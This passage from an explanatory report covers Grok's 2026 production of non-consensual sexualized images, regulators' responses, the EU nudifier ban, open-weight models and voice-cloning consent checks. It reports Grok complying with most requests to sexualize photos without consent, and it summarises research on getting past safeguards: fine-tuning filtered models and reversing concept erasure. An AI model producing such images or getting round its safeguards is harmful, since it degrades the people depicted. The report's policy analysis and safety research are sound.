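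The private versions of Grok did much worse. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They usually added that the person hadn't consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 17 of the 45, the reporter had said the picture would be used to degrade the person. In a second round at the end of the month, Grok complied with 29 of 43 (67%). With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that Grok had improved.

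The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't show how Grok would have handled such requests. But ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the reporters' prompts, or nearly identical ones, every time. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that users can still get around the blocks at OpenAI and Google.

A reporter for The Verge tested Grok on photos of himself and found that it would still undress men, and that the website didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, and that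 guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

xAI therefore seems to have controlled the public account much better than the private tools. This spared many victims a public humiliation, but a woman whose picture someone makes privately may never learn that it exists.

### What regulators did about Grok

The Canadian commissioner published his findings on June 11, 2026. xAI and X had argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner replied that the companies collected the photos and supplied the tool as part of a business, so they had to make sure the people shown had consented. He accepted that checking consent might be impractical for a general chatbot, but in his view this meant the companies needed stronger safeguards. He also thought they could have built those safeguards before launch at comparable cost, though he gave no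 figures.

He recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They declined, but agreed to annual independent audits. He could do little more because he has no power to order changes or impose fines (Reuters, *Musk’s Grok accused of violating Canadian privacy laws on deepfakes*, 2026).

British and European regulators can impose large fines but haven't finished their investigations. Ofcom opened its case against X on January 12. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, the agency has narrowed the case to illegal content and hasn't yet issued even provisional findings. In February, it also acknowledged that the Online Safety Act has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots (Ofcom, 2026).

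The EU's case, which began on January 26, concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. More broadly, she objects to platforms choosing which of their services to assess. The Commission still hadn't decided the case in early December, more than ten months after opening it.

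The restrictions of early January came before any of these regulators had reached a decision. Publicity and the prospect of penalties probably both contributed, but we can't separate their effects. Minnesota's law, which set a penalty for each violation, led xAI to change Grok in the state within weeks, although an appeals court has since put the law on hold. A specific prohibition may change a tool faster than a long inquiry into whether a company assessed its risks properly.

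Companies do notice the potential cost. SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, according to Clubic. But lax protection can also be profitable. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing such images, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. The company says it takes protecting children seriously.

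### The EU's ban on nudifiers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated July 8, 2026, added a ban on nudifiers to the AI Act. Companies had until December 2 to comply. The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It also covers systems that can produce child sexual abuse material, with very narrow exceptions, such as for the police.

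Most of the consent wording comes from EU data protection law. The consent must come from the person in the picture, so a user can't supply it by ticking a box marked "I have permission". It must also be specific, so a woman's consent to one nude picture doesn't cover a video.

A general image generator doesn't break the law merely because somebody might misuse it. The ban exempts systems with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against making the prohibited material. Köver's example is blocking requests to show a person naked. If a general chatbot lacks such safeguards, the ban applies only to the part that generates the prohibited content. This answers two of xAI's objections to the Minnesota law, which had no exception for consent and held careful companies liable too.

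But it is unclear how many failures the exemption allows. In the earlier example, independent checks on the prompt, the upload and the output let 0.6% of attempts through. For a service that receives a million attempts a year, that is 6,000 sexual deepfakes. A regulator could call those safeguards adequate because they stop 99.4% of attempts, or inadequate because thousands of people still suffer. The Commission's guidelines may help, but they are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027.

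The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* explains that nobody may place a nudification system on the EU market, put it into service or use it in the EU. The ban therefore covers a foreign operator who offers one to Europeans. The AI Act exempts people from users' duties when they act for purely personal reasons, so the classmate probably isn't covered and other laws would have to deal with him.

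National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court themselves. Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts to cover all its work under the AI Act. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudifier with sales of €3 million a year could be fined at most €210,000 if it counted as a small company, and that might be less than its yearly profit. Losing access to customers is a more serious threat to such an operator than the fine.

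The Commission seems to recognize this. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding nudifiers. In effect, it was starting to enforce the suppliers' share of the duty alongside the ban.

### Indicator's test on the first day

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that Indicator found nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of December 2. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

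To avoid undressing a real person without consent, the reporters uploaded a realistic AI-made picture to ten sites. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The operators' main effort to comply seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent.

The sites still relied on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google. The reporters also found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites. Regulators can reach these companies much more easily than they can reach the operators. The ads also suggest that Meta's checks on advertisers were still missing some obvious cases.

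The test shows that five months' notice hadn't driven the biggest nudifiers out of Europe or led them to add a visible check on uploads. It is weak evidence of what the ban will eventually achieve, because the authorities had been able to enforce it for only a few hours, and they need time to identify an operator, hear its defense and order a site closed or blocked. The traffic figures are for October, before the ban applied, so they can't show whether it reduced demand.

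The test picture also limits what we can conclude. It showed a woman who didn't exist, so no real person's consent was missing, and an operator could say that its software would have blocked a photo of a real person. The test can't rule that out, though it is hard to believe of a site that undresses a lifelike stranger for free. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest giving regulators full access to how nudifiers process uploads, or creating a legal safe harbor for tests with real photos that people have donated for the purpose.

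Regulators could better measure the ban's effect by repeating the test in six months and comparing traffic inside and outside the EU. If EU visits to the ten sites halved from 6.3 million to 3.15 million a month, the ban would appear to have prevented 3.15 million monthly visits. But if monthly visits from elsewhere rose from 31.7 million to 33.7 million, and the extra 2 million came from Europeans using software that hides their location, the real fall would be only 1.15 million. Regulators would also have to look for smaller sites that had picked up the lost customers.

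### Open-weight models in abuse

At least two of the sites in Indicator's test sent users' photos to a model they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Those operators didn't need to train their own image model. Outsiders can't easily confirm the label, and two sites are too few to estimate how common the practice is. The overall share of sexual deepfakes that come from open-weight models is also hard to estimate, because it's seldom possible to tell from a finished picture which model made it.

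Model-sharing sites provide firmer evidence of supply. In 2025 Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants, each tuned to reproduce a particular person's likeness. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making one took about 20 pictures and 15 minutes on an ordinary computer. A single download may lead to no sexual pictures or to thousands.

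Still, the Grok images came from a model that xAI kept on its own servers. A duty on large, identifiable developers would have covered that whole episode, even if it could do nothing about open-weight models.

Under the EU's rules, according to Köver, a person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model counts as the developer of a new system and is liable for it. The digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making the original developers answer for every misuse would hurt open research and leave the market to a few large companies. The rule seems fair to a developer that released its model with reasonable safeguards. It works well against a nudifier business that a regulator can identify, but hardly at all against someone who posts an altered model under a false name.

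### Whether safeguards last after release

Filtering sexual pictures out of the training data is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a user downloads the model, because there is no separate filter to switch off. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained about the results, and the company loosened the filter in the next version about two weeks later. People who wanted nudity could keep using version 1.5. Runway, which had released that version, deleted its official copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, but other people's copies stayed available.

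Users can train a filtered model to produce what the developer left out. The model can already depict bodies, skin and lighting, so it needs fairly few new examples. Ana-Maria Cretu, Klim Kireev and colleagues tested this in 2025, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abusive material. They removed pictures of children from the training data, then tuned the filtered model on a set of such pictures. This restored the missing ability, and would have done so even if the filtering had been perfect. They concluded that current filtering gives open-weight models no protection and closed models only a little.

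The effects of filtering have lasted longer in at least one other setting. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a language model's training data, and the model resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. But that was a text model, and offenders can easily find nude pictures to retrain an image model on.

Developers can also try to erase a concept after training. Minh Pham and colleagues examined seven erasure methods in 2023 and found that none fully removed the concept. They brought it back without changing the model's weights, using specially calculated inputs that act like made-up words. Both kinds of safeguard still create some work for an offender, unless someone else has already done it and shared the altered model.

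Model-sharing sites can then refuse to host the file. One such site, Civitai, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Within weeks, 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

### Consent checks at voice-cloning companies

Many voice-cloning companies don't require the read-aloud consent check described earlier. In March 2025 the American product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning services. At four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), its researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio. Those companies required only that the user tick a box confirming the right to clone the voice, much as the nudifiers in Indicator's test did. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

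The services may have changed since then, and six companies are a small sample. But these were identifiable businesses, and some of their competitors already used some form of a known technical solution. The companies lacked the motivation to adopt it, and a legal duty can change that.

An identifiable company can at least act once someone traces a fake to it. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it had cost him a dollar and taken less than 20 minutes. Investigators linked it to ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible, but thousands of people had already received the call. Requiring a live recording from the speaker before cloning a voice would have stopped him from using that service, but he could have turned to an open-weight voice model,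 which has no company to enforce such a check.

### Do offenders give up or move?

A restriction on one tool reduces total abuse only to the extent that offenders don't replace it with another. The share that moves is

*m* = rise in abuse elsewhere / fall in abuse at the restricted tool

If *m* is 0, everyone gives up, and if it is 1, the restriction only changes where the abuse happens. Researchers can seldom measure both numbers.

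Civitai's ban comes closest. If its users had to rehost all 35,000 variants in the Oxford count, the 5,000 that reached Hugging Face would put *m* at about 14%. The two counts come from different dates, and some variants probably went to private groups that nobody counted. More importantly, one copy of a popular model can serve everyone who used the original, so moving 14% of the files might preserve most of the abuse.

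People who are already committed to making deepfakes seem to move readily when a site closes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity on the three forums they studied didn't fall below its expected level after MrDeepfakes closed. Demand for nudifiers hasn't obviously shrunk either. In mid-2025, Indicator estimated that 85 nudifier sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. The ten sites in its December 2026 article had more than 38 million visits in October. The first figure is for visitors and the second is for visits, so they don't prove that use doubled, but they are hard to reconcile with a large decline.

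The Grok surge, however, is evidence that the amount of abuse is not fixed. If offenders had merely switched tools, Grok's millions of sexualized images should have come with a similar fall elsewhere, but other sources were probably not large enough. MrDeepfakes, one of the biggest forums for fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Nudifiers make many more pictures in private, so some of Grok's users may have come from them. But much of the surge was probably new abuse by people who had never looked for a nudifier and joined in because the tool was free, built into X and suddenly popular. Many of those people would probably give up if the tool refused.

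The fall on X after January 8 fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Conger and colleagues found that the early restrictions on the public account didn't extend to Grok's app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private, and some users may have moved there. Grok also wasn't the only source of such pictures on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes a post that asked users whether they had ever wished to see a neighbor or a female acquaintance undressed. He writes that X blocked his organization's research into the problem.

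xAI's own records could settle part of the question. The annual audits that it promised the Canadian commissioner are supposed to cover the app and website as well as @Grok, and to include statistics on how well the safeguards work. If attempts to make sexual deepfakes fell on all of them after January, many users probably lost interest or went to other companies' tools. If attempts rose on the app and website as they fell on X, the early restrictions mainly moved the abuse out of public view.
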